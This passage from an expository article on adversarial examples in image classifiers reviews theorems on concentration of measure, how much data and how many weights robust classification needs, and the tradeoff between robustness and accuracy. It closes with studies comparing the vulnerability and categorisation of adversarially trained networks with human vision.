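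An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a network until it no longer gave a confident label to any of their random noise images, but a single gradient step from such an image still fooled it into giving one. Shrinking the share of input space that a network labels confidently therefore doesn't by itself move the confidently labeled region far from those images.

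The work shows that the fault extends beyond inputs close to photographs, and it gives a way to measure what adversarial training leaves unfixed. To show that dimension is a cause, someone would have to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets and find that they became more robust. None of the 18 networks had been trained with that aim.

### Is an error always close by?

Some theorists argue that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in a space with many dimensions, any set that isn't tiny lies close to almost every point.

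Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a simple case in 2018, with two classes that are spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other. Suppose the inner sphere has a radius of 1, its points spread evenly over the surface, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The errors are furthest from everything else if they form a single cap. Even then, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is only about

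2.33 ÷ √500 ≈ 0.10,

where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 1% of a normal distribution. If the classifier gets only one point in a million wrong, the distance is still just 0.21.

Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere. If the sphere had 20 or so dimensions instead of 500, to match the effective dimensions of photographs, an error rate of 1% would put the nearest error about half a radius away, which is too far to count as a small perturbation.

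Another 2018 paper, by Shafahi and colleagues, replaces the sphere with the cube of all possible pixel values. Its theorem assumes that no class is packed too densely into a small part of the cube, and it weakens as the peak density rises. A class confined to a tenth of the cube's width in each of 3,000 directions has a peak density of at least 10³⁰⁰⁰, and real photographs are probably packed far more tightly.

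In 2018, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi instead assumed that a smooth generator produces every image from a vector of normally distributed random numbers. If there are two equally common classes, the smallest change to the vector that reaches the other class has an average length of at most about 0.8, however many numbers the vector has. This is small compared with the vector itself, which typically has a length of about 11.3 if it contains 128 numbers. The assumption is more plausible for photographs, since image generators work this way. But nobody knows how smooth the real process is, and a small change to the vector could make a large, visible change to the picture.

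### Do robust classifiers need more data, more weights or more mistakes?

Other theorems cover cases where a robust classifier exists but is harder to learn than an accurate one. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues analysed two classes that form round Gaussian clouds. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but photographs don't form round clouds, so this isn't a good estimate of how much more data they would need.

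Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe a setting where the gap is much larger. An accurate classifier is easy to learn there and a robust one exists, but the amount of data needed to learn the robust one grows exponentially with the dimension. On real data such as CIFAR-10, they found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance, which fits the gains developers have made by adding generated images. They also found that some directions in which the data vary only slightly help an ordinary classifier but not a robust one. This finding combines Tanay and Griffin's geometry with Ilyas and colleagues' claim that the patterns are real.

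A theorem in the 2025 supplement to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives a number of examples that is always enough. If some classifier is robust to changes of up to δ in each value, then

37 × (1/δ, rounded up)ᵈ

training examples let a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, reach a robust accuracy of 99%. With δ = 8/255 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, that is about 10⁴⁶²⁵ images. If only 20 dimensions mattered, a similar count would still give about 5 × 10³¹. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, and people learn to recognise frogs from far fewer examples. A practical robust classifier must therefore exploit some structure in images that nearest-neighbour comparison ignores.

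Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a network's size can also matter. A network needs roughly n × d weights to fit n training examples of d values each more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, while keeping its output slow to change everywhere. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that is about 154 million weights. The proof assumes noisy labels, which real datasets have to some extent, and inputs with the same concentration property as before, which is doubtful for photographs. If only 20 dimensions matter, the requirement drops to a million weights. Almost every ordinary CIFAR-10 network has more than that and is still fragile, so size alone isn't enough.

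A 2018 theorem by Tsipras and colleagues sets robustness against accuracy. It uses the same kind of two-class problem that Tramèr and Boneh later used, with one strong value and thousands of weak ones. Suppose the strong value matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong value is then 95% accurate with or without an ℓ∞ attack. To do better, a classifier has to trust the weak values whenever they disagree with the strong one, and those are the values that the attacker can reverse. By the theorem, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% then has a robust accuracy of at most

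(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × 1% = 19%.

The conflict arises because the strong value is sometimes wrong. The limit weakens as the strong value matches more of the labels, and disappears if it matches them all. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. People can nearly always tell a photograph's class by looking at it, so the visible features seem close to perfect. The measured losses in clean accuracy may therefore come more from limited data and training methods than from an unavoidable conflict.

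### What human vision shows

None of the concentration theorems assumes that the classifier is a neural network, so they should apply equally to people. Prach and Lampert point out that people are usually both accurate and robust on the tasks that matter in computer vision. If they are right, at least one of the theorems' assumptions must be false for photographs, and a classifier largely free of these sensitive directions is possible.

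People aren't completely immune, however. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations made them choose wrong labels more often. In a 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues, people could look at two altered pictures for as long as they liked before saying which looked more like a cat. They picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. These effects are small. A person leaning slightly towards "cat" can still see that the picture shows something else, while changes of the same size can make a network change its label.

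The comparison also favors humans, because these experiments, like Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, used perturbations designed for networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 suggestion by Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because it is hard to target an individual. The measurements so far therefore give only an upper bound on human robustness, just as testing a network only with transfer attacks gives an upper bound on its robustness.

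### Robust networks still sort pictures differently

Adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision in some ways. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work in which pictures optimised to change a robust network's output also changed what people saw. When earlier researchers made pictures that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently, people's answers tended to match the robust network's.

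Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks with a budget of 4/255, and searched an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked sixty people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The four networks' scores had to average 50%, because each answer agrees with exactly one network in a pair, but one network could have scored far above the others, and none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

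Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often. The pictures came from only eight classes, and the search had selected them to make robust networks disagree, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably much smaller.

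This is consistent with the networks' robustness scores, because the pictures weren't small perturbations of photographs. Adversarial training controls a network's labels only within the perturbation budget around its training images. It doesn't directly constrain where the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck" runs elsewhere, even where people find the answer obvious.
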